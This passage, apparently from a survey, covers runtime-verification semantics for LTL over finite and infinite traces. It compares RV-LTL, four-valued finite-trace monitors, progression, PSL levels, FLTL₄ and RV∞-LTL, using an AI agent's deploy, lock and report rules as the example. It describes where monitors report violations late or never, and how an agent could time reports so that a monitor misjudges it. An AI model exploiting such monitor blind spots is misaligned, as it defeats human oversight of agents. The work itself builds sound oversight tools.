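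Some formulas need larger monitors. For a formula φ of length n, the translation into an automaton can produce exponentially many states, and the power-set construction can cause a second exponential increase, so each machine has at most 2^(2^O(n)) states. Taking the product of the two machines multiplies two numbers of this size, which adds only one to the upper exponent, so the RV-LTL monitor also has at most 2^(2^O(n)) states.

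Minimisation produces the smallest possible deterministic monitor for each formula, but that monitor can still be enormous. Bauer and colleagues credit Kupferman and Vardi with the matching lower bound, which says that for some formulas every deterministic LTL₃ monitor needs 2^(2^Ω(n)) states. The bound also applies to RV-LTL, since changing the outputs ⊤p and ⊥p to ? turns any RV-LTL monitor into an LTL₃ monitor with the same states. Even for safety formulas, translation into an automaton that accepts all bad prefixes is doubly exponential, according to *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties*.

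In practice the monitors are usually small. Bauer and colleagues tested their LTL₃ construction on a widely used collection of specification patterns, and almost all the resulting monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Their implementation also avoids the second exponential increase in stored states. It stores the nondeterministic automata and, while the system runs, tracks the set of states each could be in. This saves memory but requires more computation at every step.

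## Four verdicts for runs that end

RV-LTL treats the trace as complete when choosing between ⊤p and ⊥p, but considers only infinite continuations when deciding whether the outcome is open. Infinite continuations suit a server that runs forever, but insurance claims, hospital visits and AI agents' tasks end. If every run ends, a monitor should use finite continuations to decide whether the outcome is open.

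This view took hold in research on business processes. A process such as booking a ticket runs once for each customer, and researchers call each run a case. Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, argued that infinite traces make no sense for cases, since cases are supposed to end, and restricted the continuations in RV-LTL to finite ones. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* adds that the length of the complete run is unknown in advance and has no upper bound. There are therefore still infinitely many possible continuations, each of them finite. Outside business, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures*, also adopt finite-trace semantics because a flight or a radio exchange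 eventually ends.

### Satisfied or violated, for now or for good

Let u ⊨ φ mean that φ is true on the trace u under the finite-trace reading. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, define the four verdicts as follows:

- **PS**, permanently satisfied: u ⊨ φ, and uw ⊨ φ for every finite continuation w.
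- **CS**, currently satisfied: u ⊨ φ, but uw violates φ for some finite continuation w.
- **CV**, currently violated: u violates φ, but uw ⊨ φ for some finite continuation w.
- **PV**, permanently violated: u violates φ, and so does uw for every finite continuation w.

Exactly one of these holds after any trace. The definition needs one logic, whereas RV-LTL needs two. The verdicts are ordered PV ⊏ CV ⊏ CS ⊏ PS, the same kind of chain as in RV-LTL, and negating a formula swaps PS with PV and CS with CV. Impartiality and anticipation hold by definition, as long as "continuation" means a finite one. Two formulas that agree on all finite traces get the same verdict after every trace, so a tool can simplify a formula by any law of LTLf before it builds the monitor. In RV-LTL, simplifying a formula by an LTL equivalence can change the verdict.

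On the agent's trace the verdicts are:

| After step | Event | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none yet) | CS | CS | CV |
| 1 | lock | CS | CV | CV |
| 2 | approve | PS | CV | CV |
| 3 | unlock | PS | CS | CV |
| 4 | report | PS | CS | PS |
| 5 | lock | PS | CV | PS |

From step 1 onwards, every entry matches the RV-LTL verdict, with CS for ⊤p and CV for ⊥p. The two domains differ on some other formulas, because a formula can hold on an infinite continuation but on no finite one. The entries are easier to check here because a single finite continuation shows that a verdict is open. After step 1, P1 is only currently satisfied because one deployment would violate it, and P2 is only currently violated because one release would satisfy it.

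The table includes a row for step 0 because *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* also evaluates formulas on the empty trace. With no steps to check, "always" is true there and "eventually" is false. P3 therefore starts at CV and ¬P3 at CS, whereas an RV-LTL monitor starts both at ⊤p by convention. Bare facts are still awkward because deploy and ¬deploy are both false on the empty trace, which has no step at which either could hold.

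For a rule about the next step, the verdict can depend on whether the rule uses the strong or the weak next operator. Suppose the agent must release the lock in the step right after taking it. Written as G(lock → X unlock), the rule is CV after step 1. With the weak next, G(lock → Xʷ unlock), it is CS, because a run that stopped there would obey it. After step 2 both versions are PV, because the agent got an approval instead of releasing the lock.

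### What business-process monitors added

Maggi and colleagues wrote their rules in Declare, a language that describes a process by constraints rather than by a flowchart and permits whatever the constraints do not forbid. Its "response" constraint has the same form as P2, G(r → F a). Their display used red for permanent violations, yellow for violations that later events could repair, and green for both satisfied verdicts. They merged the two satisfied verdicts because a business constraint is rarely satisfied for good. For the agent, merging them would hide P1's change from CS to PS at step 2, after which nobody needs to watch for unapproved deployments.

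Because PV never changes, once an agent has broken P1, the monitor's verdict stays the same however many more unapproved deployments follow. Maggi and colleagues implemented three ways to continue monitoring after a violation. The monitor can ignore the broken rule from then on, reset it to its initial state, or skip the offending event and return the rule to its state before that event.

Resetting and skipping can give different results. In an example from Maggi and colleagues, an investor who receives money has to invest it in bonds or stocks before receiving more. The investor receives money three times in a row and then buys bonds. The second receipt breaks the rule. If the monitor resets, the first sum no longer counts as waiting for investment, so the third receipt is allowed and the monitor reports only one violation. If the monitor skips the second receipt instead, the first sum is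 still waiting, so the monitor reports a second violation at the third receipt. Maggi and colleagues recommend neither approach, since the choice depends on the application.

### Rules that can no longer all be kept

Separate monitors can miss a violation that follows from several rules together. This happened under RV-LTL with F deploy and G ¬deploy, and it still happens when continuations are finite. On a trace where p has not yet held, F p is CV and G ¬p is CS, but their conjunction is already PV. No truth table for "and" can give the right verdict in every case. If q is another fact that has not held, F p and G ¬q are also CV and CS, but their conjunction is only CV.

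F p and G ¬p contradict each other from the start, but rules that are compatible at first can also come into conflict partway through a run. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* gives an example from ticket booking. A customer who pays must later get a ticket, and a booking may not include both a ticket and a cancellation. In the example, a customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels. The first rule is CV, because the company has not issued a ticket but still could. The second is CS, because the booking does not yet include a ticket. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own, but only issuing a ticket would satisfy the first, and that would break the second. Their conjunction is therefore PV from the moment of the cancellation. Without a monitor for the conjunction, the violation would be detected only when the company issued the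 ticket or the case ended without one.

The remedy is to run a global monitor for the conjunction of all the rules alongside a local monitor for each rule. Maggi and colleagues combine them in one automaton. Each state records the status of every rule, and a separate mark shows whether the run can still reach a state where all the rules hold. Building the automaton is the hard part, but once it exists, processing an event takes constant time regardless of the number of rules.

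*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* introduces metaconstraints, which are rules about the verdicts on other rules. A metaconstraint can state which of two conflicting rules takes priority, since detecting the conflict does not settle this. It can also impose a new duty after a violation. For the agent, a metaconstraint could require a rollback whenever P1 becomes PV. Metaconstraints are formulas in LDLf, a logic that extends LTLf with regular expressions. LDLf can express "φ is now CS" for any formula φ, so the ordinary monitoring method also works for metaconstraints.

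### One automaton, labelled by reachability

The RV-LTL monitor was a product of two machines, one of which came from Büchi automata. With finite continuations, a single deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying φ is enough. Each state gets its label from the states that a run can still reach from it:

- An accepting state is PS if every reachable state is accepting, and CS otherwise.
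- A non-accepting state is PV if no reachable state is accepting, and CV otherwise.

This works because a trace leads to exactly one state of a deterministic automaton, and the continuations of the trace are the paths from that state. A nondeterministic automaton could be in several states with different labels. (The preprint of *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* misprints the condition for CV, so that no state can meet it. The rule above is the one that Winkler and colleagues give.)

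Their example is the formula Xʷ G a ∧ F b, which requires a to hold at every step from the second on and b to hold at some step, possibly the first. The automaton has four states.

| State | Trace so far | Next state | Accepting? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | B if the step has b, otherwise C | no | CV |
| B | b has occurred, and a has not failed since step 2 | B if the step has a, otherwise D | yes | CS |
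| C | b has not occurred, and a has not failed since step 2 | B with a and b, C with only a, D without a | no | CV |
| D | a has failed at step 2 or later | D | no | PV |

State B is accepting, but a step without a leads from it to D, so B is labelled CS. States A and C are not accepting but can both reach B, so they are labelled CV. Nothing leads out of D. A three-step trace with a in every step and b only in the last passes through C, C and B, giving the verdicts CV, CV and CS.

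For P2 the automaton again has the two states "free" and "held". "Free" is accepting, and each state is reachable from the other, so "free" is labeled CS and "held" is labeled CV. The construction is simpler than the one for RV-LTL, but in the worst case the automaton is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Rewriting the formula instead

Winkler and colleagues propose a method that, instead of building an automaton, adapts formula progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza introduced in a 2000 paper on planning. The adapted version rewrites the formula twice after each step, once as if the run continued and once as if it ended there. It replaces each atomic fact with true or false according to the step, and rewrites each part of an "and" or "or" separately. The rules for the temporal operators are below, where φ′ is the rewritten form of φ.

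| Formula | If the run goes on | If the run ends here |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ | false |
| Xʷ φ | φ | true |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | φ′ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | φ′ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ′ |

(The paper derives G from release, and its printed rule for release has the two arguments the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would turn every "always" into false.)

Before the first step, the monitor pushes all negations inward until they apply only to atomic facts. It then does the following after each step:

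1. It rewrites the formula as if the run ended here. The result is true or false and shows whether the trace satisfies the original formula now.
2. It rewrites the formula as if the run went on. The result is the remainder.
3. If the trace satisfies the formula now, the monitor tests whether any finite trace violates the remainder. The verdict is CS if one does and PS if none does.
4. If the trace violates the formula now, the monitor tests whether any finite trace satisfies the remainder. The verdict is CV if one does and PV if none does.
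5. It keeps the remainder as the formula for the next step.

For Xʷ G a ∧ F b on the same three-step trace, the verdict after the first step is CV. If the run ended there, the weak next would be true but F b would be false, so the formula would be violated. The remainder, G a ∧ F b, is still satisfiable. The second step changes neither the remainder nor the verdict. At the third step b holds, so the formula would be true if the run ended there. The remainder is now G a, which some traces violate, so the verdict is CS.

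After the agent takes the lock, the remainder for P2 is F unlock ∧ P2, which is the pending obligation together with the original rule. When the agent releases the lock, the remainder is P2 again. A supervisor can therefore see from the remainder what is still outstanding, as well as whether anything is. Winkler and colleagues note that when the specification is a conjunction of many rules, progression can also return a verdict for each rule, which is hard to do with a single large automaton.

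The satisfiability tests detect a conflict such as F p ∧ G ¬p at the first step, without relying on a simplifier to recognise contradictions. They are the slowest part of the method, since satisfiability in LTLf is PSPACE-complete. Each rewriting can also double the length of the formula, so the remainder may grow exponentially with the length of the trace. With suitable simplification, however, only finitely many different remainders can occur, because each corresponds to a state of the automaton. Remainders therefore repeat, so the program stores the result of every test for reuse.

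One of the two tests is unnecessary for some formulas. Winkler and colleagues call a formula a safety property if every finite trace that violates it has a prefix that no finite continuation can repair. Such a formula is never CV, and a co-safety property, its dual, is never CS. Unlike the similar observation about RV-LTL, this also holds for formulas with a next operator, because both the classification and the verdicts use finite traces. The rule that the agent must release the lock within three steps is no longer a safety property in this sense when written with strong nexts, because a run that ends right after the agent takes the lock violates it, though a release could still have repaired the violation.

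### How the two methods compare

Winkler and colleagues tested automata, progression and a combination of the two on two collections of formulas. The combination starts monitoring by progression while a second thread builds the automaton, and switches to the automaton if it is ready in time.

The first collection came from a 2025 competition in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems from specifications. It had 1,744 formulas, each with up to three traces of 500 steps, for a total of 4,471 formula–trace pairs. The second collection came from public event logs of real business processes. A mining tool extracted Declare constraints from each log, and the conjunction of these constraints was monitored on 100 random traces from the same log, which gave 3,637 pairs. Each method had 180 seconds per pair.

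All the methods gave the same verdicts wherever they finished. Over both collections, progression handled 18% more pairs than automata, and the combination about 30% more. Where automata and progression both finished, automata were about twice as fast. For the business processes, the results were as follows (Lydia and Spot are two programs for building the automata):

| Method | Pairs finished, of 3,637 | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) |
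|---|---|---|---|
| Automata (Lydia) | 2,621 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Automata (Spot) | 2,621 | 0.01 | 2.11 |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 | 2.71 |
| Combination | 3,577 | 0.11 | 4.42 |

The times cover only the pairs that each method finished, so methods that solved more of the hard ones have higher means. Progression finished 35% more of these pairs than automata did, so its advantage on the competition formulas must have been much smaller. The two methods succeeded on rather different competition formulas, so combining them helped.

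Almost all automata failures occurred during construction, which also took more than 90% of the automata's total time. Progression did better on formulas of size above about 1,000 or with more than about 80 atomic facts. Whenever progression ran out of time on a pair that automata could handle, the final verdict was PS or PV. To reach either verdict, the monitor has to show that no trace satisfies a formula, and this was harder for the satisfiability checker than finding a trace that does. Progression's failures are more worrying than those of automata because PV is the verdict on which a supervisor would most want to act quickly.

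The comparison somewhat disadvantages automata, because one automaton can serve for any number of traces. Winkler and colleagues concede that a longer construction time may be worthwhile when many runs share a specification. The business collection is also less varied than its size suggests. At 100 traces per log, the 3,637 pairs represent about 36 specifications, and the 914 extra pairs that progression finished represent about nine. There is good evidence that automata construction can fail on large conjunctions of rules, but the exact percentages depend on a few specifications.

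### Rules about numbers

An agent's rules may also involve quantities, such as a budget that must never grow. Winkler and colleagues extend LTLf with linear arithmetic, where x′ is the value of x at the next step. Their example G(x′ > x) ∧ F(x = 2) requires x to keep increasing and to equal 2 at some point. A constraint that mentions x′ counts as true at the last step.

If x is 0 and then 3, the formula is PV, since x has passed 2 and may not decrease. Labelling by reachability gets this wrong. It uses the automaton for Xʷ G a ∧ F b, where a means "x is greater than before" and b means "x = 2". The trace ends in state C, which is labelled CV because the automaton treats a and b as unrelated and so allows b to occur later. Progression inserts the observed values into the formula. After the second step, the remainder is (x > 3) ∧ G(x′ > x) ∧ F(x = 2), which no trace satisfies, so the verdict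 is PV. An earlier repair of the automaton method adds a graph of the values the variables can take, but this graph may be infinite.

Felli and colleagues proved in 2023 that the monitoring problem for this logic is undecidable, so any monitor that gives only correct verdicts must fail to answer on some inputs. The difficulty lies entirely in deciding whether a verdict is current or permanent. Checking whether the trace satisfies the formula now only requires evaluating finitely many constraints on known numbers, so a monitor that runs out of time can still report the result of that check.

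Monitoring may still be solvable for individual formulas. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) calls monitoring solvable for a property if some procedure computes its verdict after any trace. Winkler and colleagues show that progression always terminates if, for example, the constraints only compare rational variables with each other or with constants. The rule that a budget never grows belongs to this class. On 36 arithmetic test cases from the literature, progression solved 32, and their automaton-based monitor solved 19 of those 32. The set is small and includes each formula in both an integer and a real-number version, but the gap is wide.

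### In what sense P2 becomes monitorable

Winkler and colleagues remark that every LTLf formula is monitorable, while some LTL formulas are not. P2 was the example of a rule that is not monitorable, so interpreting it in LTLf seems to avoid the problem.

It does not guarantee a settled verdict during the run. After any trace, one more step with a lock and no release makes P2 CV, and one more step with a release makes it CS. P2 therefore never reaches PS or PV, and every trace is still an ugly prefix under Bauer and colleagues' definition, applied to finite continuations. The remark is true if "monitorable" means that a monitor can compute the correct one of the four verdicts after every trace. A monitor can do this because every LTLf formula without arithmetic has a deterministic automaton. RV-LTL can also monitor every LTL formula in that sense, including P2, so the contrast between the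 two logics is weaker than it sounds.

If runs are assumed to be finite, CS or CV becomes final once the monitor detects that the run is over, because no continuation remains. Maggi and colleagues signal the end with a special event, which turns every pending violation into a permanent one. P2 might never get a final verdict on an infinite run, but on a finite run it gets one at the last step. Until then the monitor can report only that the lock is still held, so an agent that has held it for a thousand steps gets the same verdict, CV, as one that has just taken it.

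## Four verdicts read off the structure of the formula

The monitors described so far have to check how a run could continue to tell a violation that can still be repaired from one that can't. They either build an automaton in advance or test a formula for satisfiability after each step. Hardware engineers use a set of four verdicts that requires neither. A monitor computes the verdict recursively from the formula and the observed steps, but it leaves the verdict open for some runs that can no longer succeed.

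### Three views of a truncated trace

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) is motivated by problems such as simulation. A simulated chip runs only as long as the test, so a request near the end may lack its grant only because the test was too short. An engineer could replace the strong until in the rule with a weak one, but would then need separate rules for simulation and model checking. The paper leaves the rule unchanged and offers three ways to evaluate it where the trace breaks off. The neutral view is the finite-trace reading. When the trace leaves doubt about the formula, the weak view makes it true and the strong view makes it false.

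Let u = a₁…aₙ, and let uᵢ be the part of u from step i onwards, which is empty if i > n. The clauses for the weak and strong views are:

- A fact p holds weakly if u is empty or p belongs to a₁. It holds strongly if u is not empty and p belongs to a₁.
- ¬φ holds weakly if φ does not hold strongly, and strongly if φ does not hold weakly.
- φ ∧ ψ holds in either view if both parts hold in that view.
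- X φ holds in either view if φ holds in that view on u₂.
- φ U ψ holds in either view if, for some k ≥ 1, ψ holds in that view on uₖ and φ does on every uⱼ with j < k.

In the last clause, k may lie beyond the end of the trace, where every formula holds weakly and none holds strongly. So F φ holds weakly on every finite trace, and G φ holds strongly on none. The choice between strong and weak operators also makes no difference, since until behaves like weak until in the weak view, and weak until behaves like until in the strong view.

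Eisner and colleagues prove that any formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and any that holds neutrally also holds weakly. They also prove that strong satisfaction on a trace carries over to every extension, and weak satisfaction to every prefix. On infinite sequences, all three views coincide with ordinary LTL. So if a formula holds strongly on u, every infinite continuation of u satisfies it, and if it doesn't hold weakly on u, every infinite continuation violates it.

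### The four levels of PSL

Three yes-or-no answers could combine in eight ways, but the order of strength leaves only four. They correspond to the four levels of satisfaction in PSL (Property Specification Language), an IEEE standard for stating what a chip should do:

| Strong view | Neutral view | Weak view | PSL level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | holds strongly | P1 after the approval |
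| false | true | true | holds, but not strongly | P2 while the lock is free |
| false | false | true | pending | P3 before the report |
| false | false | false | fails | P1 after an unapproved deployment |

P2, which no finite trace can settle, always stays in the two middle rows.

*A Practical Introduction to PSL*, a textbook that GlobalSpec hosts online, explains the levels by what could happen if the simulation continued. If a property holds strongly, nothing can undo that. If it is pending, it doesn't hold yet, and continuing "could go either way". If it fails, no extension of the trace can make it hold. Read literally, these levels are the verdicts PS, CS, CV and PV of the business-process monitors. The three views don't quite give those verdicts, because a formula can hold weakly even when no real continuation satisfies it.

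Allowing artificial continuations closes the gap. In *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, Eisner and Fisman describe an equivalent formulation with two special steps, written ⊤ and ⊥, which here are not verdicts. The step ⊤ satisfies every Boolean expression, even false, and ⊥ satisfies none, not even true. A formula holds weakly on a trace u if it holds on u followed by ⊤ forever, and strongly if it holds on u followed by ⊥ forever. One then needs to check only these two continuations instead of all the real ones, and on each of them the value of every subformula past the end of the trace is known in advance.

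### FLTL₄: the same verdicts in one pass

Leucker presents a four-valued semantics, FLTL₄, that is impartial without being anticipatory. It uses the verdicts of RV-LTL, ⊥ ⊏ ⊥p ⊏ ⊤p ⊏ ⊤, and assigns the middle two where the trace runs out:

- If u has a second step, X φ and Xʷ φ both get the verdict on φ from that step onwards.
- If u has only one step, X φ gets ⊥p and Xʷ φ gets ⊤p.

An atomic proposition gets ⊤ if it holds at the current step and ⊥ if it does not. "And", "or" and "not" are the meet, join and complement of the lattice. The unwinding laws reduce "until", "eventually" and "always" to the two next operators.

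On non-empty traces, FLTL₄ agrees with the PSL levels, with ⊤ for "holds strongly", ⊤p for "holds", ⊥p for "pending" and ⊥ for "fails". The proof goes clause by clause. On a one-step trace, for example, X φ holds weakly but neither neutrally nor strongly, so it is pending in PSL, and FLTL₄ gives it ⊥p. Meet and join act separately on the weak, neutral and strong views, and the complement swaps the weak and strong views, as negation does.

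As under FLTL, P2 unwinds to:

P2 ≡ (¬lock ∨ unlock ∨ X F unlock) ∧ Xʷ P2.

At step 1 the agent takes the lock. Both ¬lock and unlock get ⊥. No further step is available yet, so X F unlock gets ⊥p and Xʷ P2 gets ⊤p. The verdict on the whole is

(⊥ ⊔ ⊥ ⊔ ⊥p) ⊓ ⊤p = ⊥p.

For the next step, the monitor deletes the settled parts and removes the next operators from the rest, which leaves F unlock ∧ P2. Progression gave the same remainder. Winkler and colleagues would test it for satisfiability, but an FLTL₄ monitor waits for the next step. When the release comes at step 3, F unlock gets ⊤, P2 gets ⊤p, and the verdict rises to ⊤p.

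In Leucker's construction, progression leads to a Mealy machine, which attaches each output to a transition instead of a state. The remainder alone does not determine the verdict. After one step, X unlock and Xʷ unlock both leave the remainder unlock, but the verdict is ⊥p for the first and ⊤p for the second.

FLTL₄ gives the same verdicts as RV-LTL at every step on all three of the agent's rules. In general, the two can differ only where RV-LTL gives a settled verdict and FLTL₄ a presumptive one. This is because FLTL₄'s settled verdicts are always correct, by the theorems about the strong and weak views, and where both give a presumptive verdict, both use the finite-trace reading to choose between ⊤p and ⊥p.

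### A formula that can never come true

F(p ∧ ¬p) requires p and its negation to hold at the same step. No sequence satisfies it, finite or infinite, so RV-LTL outputs ⊥ after the first step and the business-process monitor outputs PV before it. FLTL₄ unwinds the formula to

(p ∧ ¬p) ∨ X F(p ∧ ¬p).

Whatever the first step contains, the left-hand part gets ⊥ and the right-hand part gets ⊥p, so the verdict is ⊥p. The remainder is F(p ∧ ¬p) again, so the verdict is ⊥p at every later step too. In PSL's terms, the formula stays pending forever. Its negation G(¬p ∨ p), a tautology, stays at ⊤p.

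Simplifying p ∧ ¬p to false is not enough, because F false also gets the verdict ⊥p. The monitor must also simplify F false to false. The two are equivalent in LTL but not in FLTL₄, so adding this rule changes the semantics, and the verdict then depends on which simplifications the programmer included.

Nobody would write F(p ∧ ¬p) on purpose, but contradictions can hide in longer formulas. Eisner and colleagues give the example

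(G(q ∨ FG p) ∧ G(r ∨ FG ¬p)) ∨ G q ∨ G r.

Suppose q and r have each failed at some step. The last two disjuncts are then false, and the first requires p to eventually hold forever and also to eventually fail forever, which is impossible. The formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r, and a monitor given that shorter version would report the violation immediately, while a monitor given the original formula never reports it.

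Conflicts between rules go unreported for the same reason. In the ticket-booking example, once the customer has paid and cancelled, FLTL₄ assigns ⊥p to the duty to issue a ticket and ⊤p to the ban on combining a ticket with a cancellation. Their conjunction gets the meet of these verdicts, ⊥p, although no continuation satisfies both rules. A global monitor for the conjunction therefore adds no information to what the separate monitors report. FLTL₄ verdicts, unlike those of RV-LTL, can be computed from the verdicts on a formula's parts, but only because FLTL₄'s semantics treats ⊥p as the correct verdict in this case.

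FLTL₄ outputs ⊥ late for some violations and never for others. For G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), it outputs ⊥p at a step where p is false and ⊥ only at the next step. Kupferman and Vardi's notion of an informative prefix distinguishes the two cases. An informative prefix is, roughly, a bad prefix that contains enough to explain why the formula failed. Eisner and colleagues prove that a finite trace is informative for a formula exactly when the formula does not hold weakly on it, so FLTL₄ outputs ⊥ on exactly the informative prefixes.

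Eisner and Fisman describe three classes of safety formulas. A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with P1. It is accidentally safe if every violating sequence has an informative prefix, which may come later than the first bad prefix, as with G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). It is pathologically safe if some violating sequence has no informative prefix, as with F(p ∧ ¬p). An FLTL₄ monitor can permanently miss a violation only if the formula is pathologically safe.

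### Rules about many objects

In *Quantified Event Automata*, Barringer, Falcone and colleagues use a related set of verdicts for rules about data. Events carry values, as in bid(item, amount), and a rule combines an automaton with quantifiers such as "for every item". The monitor in effect runs a copy of the automaton for each combination of values it has seen.

The four verdicts are strong success, weak success, weak failure and strong failure, where "strong" means that no extension can change the result. Individual states get their labels by reachability, as in the business-process monitors, with "strongly successful" for PS and "strongly failing" for PV. What the monitor may report for the whole rule then depends on the quantifiers:

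- If all of them are universal, one copy in a strongly failing state is enough for strong failure. Bids of 1, 10 and 5 on the same item break the rule that bids must rise, and no later bid can mend that.
- If all of them are existential, one copy in a strongly successful state is enough for strong success.
- If the rule mixes the two kinds, the monitor reports only weak verdicts.

The restriction on mixed rules is safe, but it makes some verdicts weaker than they need to be. Suppose a rule requires that, for every agent, some reviewer approves it before it deploys anything. Once an agent has deployed without approval, the rule is permanently violated, because no reviewer, including one who appears later, can have approved it beforehand. The monitor still reports only weak failure, because the rule mixes "every" with "some". The labels also don't depend on the stored values, which led to the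 wrong verdict in the arithmetic example with x′ > x.

### What the recursion saves

An FLTL₄ monitor makes one pass through the current formula at each step and does not need to solve a satisfiability problem. Each pass is fast only while the formula stays small, and the formula can grow as it does in ordinary progression. The advantage is clearer in the size of automata. For a safety formula of length n, Eisner and Fisman cite a nondeterministic automaton with 2^O(n) states that recognises all the informative prefixes, whereas one for all the bad prefixes can need doubly exponentially many states.

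For some rules the monitor misses no violations, though it may report them late. Eisner and Fisman report that a formula is safe and not pathological exactly when weakening all its operators, with negations pushed inward, leaves its meaning unchanged. If a rule is written only with weak operators, the monitor will therefore report every violation eventually. Further limits on the syntax make the automaton even smaller. PSL has a "simple subset", in which, as Accellera's *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* puts it informally, time moves forward from left to right through a property. The subset includes the rule "if a, then b three cycles later" but not "if a now and b three cycles later, then c now", because a checker could not determine whether c was needed until three cycles later. For a closely related language with only weak operators, which can express P1, an automaton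 of size O(n) recognises the informative prefixes.

Computational complexity also decided how the hardware languages treat resets. When a chip resets, its outstanding obligations lapse, and the designer wants to know only whether anything had gone wrong before. Under one possible definition, nothing has gone wrong if the steps before the reset have some extension that satisfies the rule. Eisner and Fisman note that model checking then becomes non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time. With the weak view at the reset, model checking remains PSPACE-complete, as for plain LTL.

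They also consider the search for an extension wrong in principle here. They want an obligation to lapse at the reset whether or not anyone could have met it. For example, the rule "busy until false" can never be satisfied, but they want it to survive a reset as long as busy has held at every step so far. The "false" might stand for a complicated formula that nobody has recognised as unsatisfiable.

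The trade is easiest to accept in simulation, where a late report does little harm because the chip isn't in use and the engineer can rerun the test. A designer can also catch rules that contradict each other from the start, such as F deploy and G ¬deploy, with one satisfiability check before the run. That check would not have caught the ticket conflict, which arises only during the run. If someone has to act on such a conflict before the run ends, the monitor needs to examine the continuations.

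## When presumptive verdicts mislead, and semantics that converge

RV-LTL, the business-process monitors and FLTL₄ all use the finite-trace reading to choose between their two middle verdicts. If the run ends, the last choice is correct. But on some infinite runs, RV-LTL's presumptive verdict is wrong at every step, as Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider showed in *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL* (2012). The paper also proposes a semantics, RV∞-LTL, whose verdicts converge to the truth about the infinite run.

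### Three runs that RV-LTL gets wrong

The formula FG a means that from some step on, a always holds. The rule FG a ∨ FG ¬a therefore requires a to settle down, either to true or to false. A run on which a holds at every second step violates it. RV-LTL nevertheless gives ⊤p after every step of that run:

1. Any trace can continue with a forever, which satisfies the rule, or with further alternation, which violates it. LTL₃ therefore outputs ?, and the finite-trace reading decides.
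2. On a finite trace, FG a is true if a holds from some step through to the end. The last step can serve as that step, so FG a is true exactly when a holds at the last step.
3. In the same way, FG ¬a is true exactly when a does not hold at the last step.
4. One of the two is always the case, so the disjunction is true and the verdict is ⊤p.

This derivation does not depend on the run alternating. The rule gets ⊤p after every non-empty trace of every run, so its monitor could output ⊤p without reading the trace. For a formula without a next operator, the finite-trace reading amounts to repeating the last step forever. Everything has settled down in such a sequence, so RV-LTL in effect presumes what the rule is supposed to check.

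Morgenstern and colleagues also use the variant FG p₁ ∨ FG p₂, which does get ⊥p when a trace ends with neither fact holding. But if p₁ and p₂ take turns holding, the verdict is again ⊤p at every step. They attribute this to how RV-LTL treats disjunction. The verdict doesn't depend on which side made the disjunction true at earlier steps, so the two sides can alternate forever without changing it.

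The second example goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose the agent works with two locks and must release each one after taking it:

G(lock₁ → F unlock₁) ∧ G(lock₂ → F unlock₂).

At odd steps the agent takes lock 1 and releases lock 2, and at even steps it takes lock 2 and releases lock 1. It releases every lock one step after taking it, so the infinite run obeys the rule. But it holds one lock after every step, so the verdict is always ⊥p. Separate monitors for the two halves of the rule would each alternate between ⊥p and ⊤p, always giving opposite verdicts. Morgenstern and colleagues find this example less troubling than the first, because a negative verdict on a run that obeys the rule may be acceptable.

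The third example is G X a, which requires a to hold at every step after the first. The strong next makes X a false at the last step of any trace, so G X a is false on every finite trace. On a run where a always holds, the monitor outputs ⊥p forever. The weak next causes the opposite error, giving F Xʷ a the verdict ⊤p at every step of a run where a never holds.

This last objection is the weakest, because an engineer can avoid it. As long as a holds, G Xʷ a gets ⊤p, and X G a, which is equivalent to G X a in LTL, gets ⊤p from the second step on. The example is therefore another case of LTL-equivalent formulas with different presumptive verdicts. The first two formulas contain no next operator, so replacing a strong next with a weak one can't repair them.

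### Two kinds of convergence

The remedy depends on Manna and Pnueli's classification of LTL properties. Safety and guarantee properties are at the bottom, together with their Boolean combinations. Above them are two larger classes, persistence and recurrence. A persistence property, such as FG a, requires something to hold from some step on. A recurrence property, such as GF a, requires something to happen infinitely often. P2 is a recurrence property because a run obeys it exactly when the agent is free of pending releases at infinitely many steps.

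For persistence, a monitor can output "bad" only finitely often on runs that obey the rule and infinitely often on all others. No monitor can do this for every recurrence rule. Suppose one did so for GF report, which requires the agent to file infinitely many reports. The agent could file no reports until the monitor outputs "bad", which must happen eventually because a run without further reports violates the rule. The agent could then file one report, wait for the next "bad", and repeat this forever. This run contains infinitely many reports, so it obeys the rule, yet the monitor outputs "bad" infinitely often. For recurrence, the most one can ask is that the monitor output "good" infinitely often on exactly the runs that obey the rule.

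Morgenstern and colleagues therefore use a separate set of verdicts for each class. A persistence formula gets ⊤, ⊥, ⊤FG or ⊥FG, and a recurrence formula gets ⊤, ⊥, ⊤GF or ⊥GF. The labels matter because if a monitor alternates forever between its two presumptive verdicts, the run violates a persistence formula but satisfies a recurrence formula.

### The breakpoint rule

RV∞-LTL keeps the settled verdicts of LTL₃ and replaces only the finite-trace reading. It has a single next operator, whose meaning at the end of the trace depends on where it stands. Within a safety formula it is weak, and within a guarantee formula it is strong. G X a therefore keeps a favourable verdict for as long as a holds, and F X a keeps an unfavourable one until a has held at some step after the first. (The printed clause for "and" in safety formulas overlooks the case where one part is already settled as true. Taken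 literally, it would make G a false after the first step.)

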